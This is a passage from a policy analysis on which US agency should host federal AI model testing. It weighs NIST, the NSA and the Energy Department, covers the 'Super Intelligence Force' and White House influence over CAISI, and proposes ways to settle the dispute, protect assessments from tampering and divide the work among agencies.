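On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy. He had just told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which is also why CAISI became CAISSI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's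 role, which makes the report due around the beginning of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in early October giving the group a role in enforcing the accord.

The force could still affect the choice of host. None of its four named leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, while Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which include the NSA. Its recommendations might therefore favour the NSA, though it has not published any yet.

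Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because seeing CAISI's results first would make it easier for the White House to use or suppress them.

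### What would settle the argument

Much of the disagreement is about which ingredient is hardest to borrow. People who favour NIST tend to think it is developers' trust, whereas the case for Energy or the NSA assumes that it is secret knowledge and the people who have it. Officials could test both views:

- They could give the same models an open test and a classified test in each subject. If the classified test rarely changed the conclusion, NIST could do most of the work and borrow experts for the rest. If it often did, the agency that owns the secrets should run the tests in that subject.
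- They could compare what developers give each agency, including how early the model arrives, whether its safeguards are off and whether testers see its full reasoning. If the NSA gets the same access as CAISI, NIST loses much of its advantage.

The government may already have some of this evidence. CAISI has its own evaluations, and NNSA has unpublished results for Claude. But the NSA's deputy director would not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, so outsiders can't make the second comparison.

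The proposal for research centres raises a separate disagreement over whether one agency can be trusted to find its own mistakes. Officials could add a few faulty tasks to a test, such as questions with the wrong answer in the key, and count how many the agency's reviewers and an outside centre each catch. If the agency catches nearly all of them, a review by the outside centre isn't worth the delay. The centre could review the tasks before a model arrives, so this wouldn't use up any of the 30 days.

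The dispute over publication is about whether reports help attackers or make developers less willing to cooperate. Britain's experience is mildly reassuring, since UK AISI publishes often and still gets access to most of the models it wants to test. Keeping results secret also makes political interference harder to detect. CAISI could protect itself a little by sending a dated copy of each assessment to the Commerce Department's inspector general before the White House sees it, so Congress could later check whether anyone had changed it.

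No choice of host guarantees that a president will listen to the testbed's findings. CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision to block Mythos, and as Transformer points out, neither federal officials nor developers have any legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. The June order at least gives the NSA's judgement some weight, but only on cyber abilities. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a virus, the order wouldn't require any official to decide how to respond.

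On the evidence so far, dividing the work seems better than moving all of it to one agency. NIST would receive the models and run the open tests, the NSA would run the classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would run the nuclear tests and supply many of the biologists. TRAINS already resembles this arrangement, but it depends on the agencies' voluntary cooperation. Congress could give NIST a separate fund to pay the other agencies, require them to supply a set number of cleared specialists within days of a request, and make anyone who blocks a report explain why in writing.

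Congress may find it easier to strengthen this arrangement than to replace it. Moving the testbed would also change which congressional committee oversees it, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. The drawback of a shared testbed is that it can't finish its work until the slowest member does.
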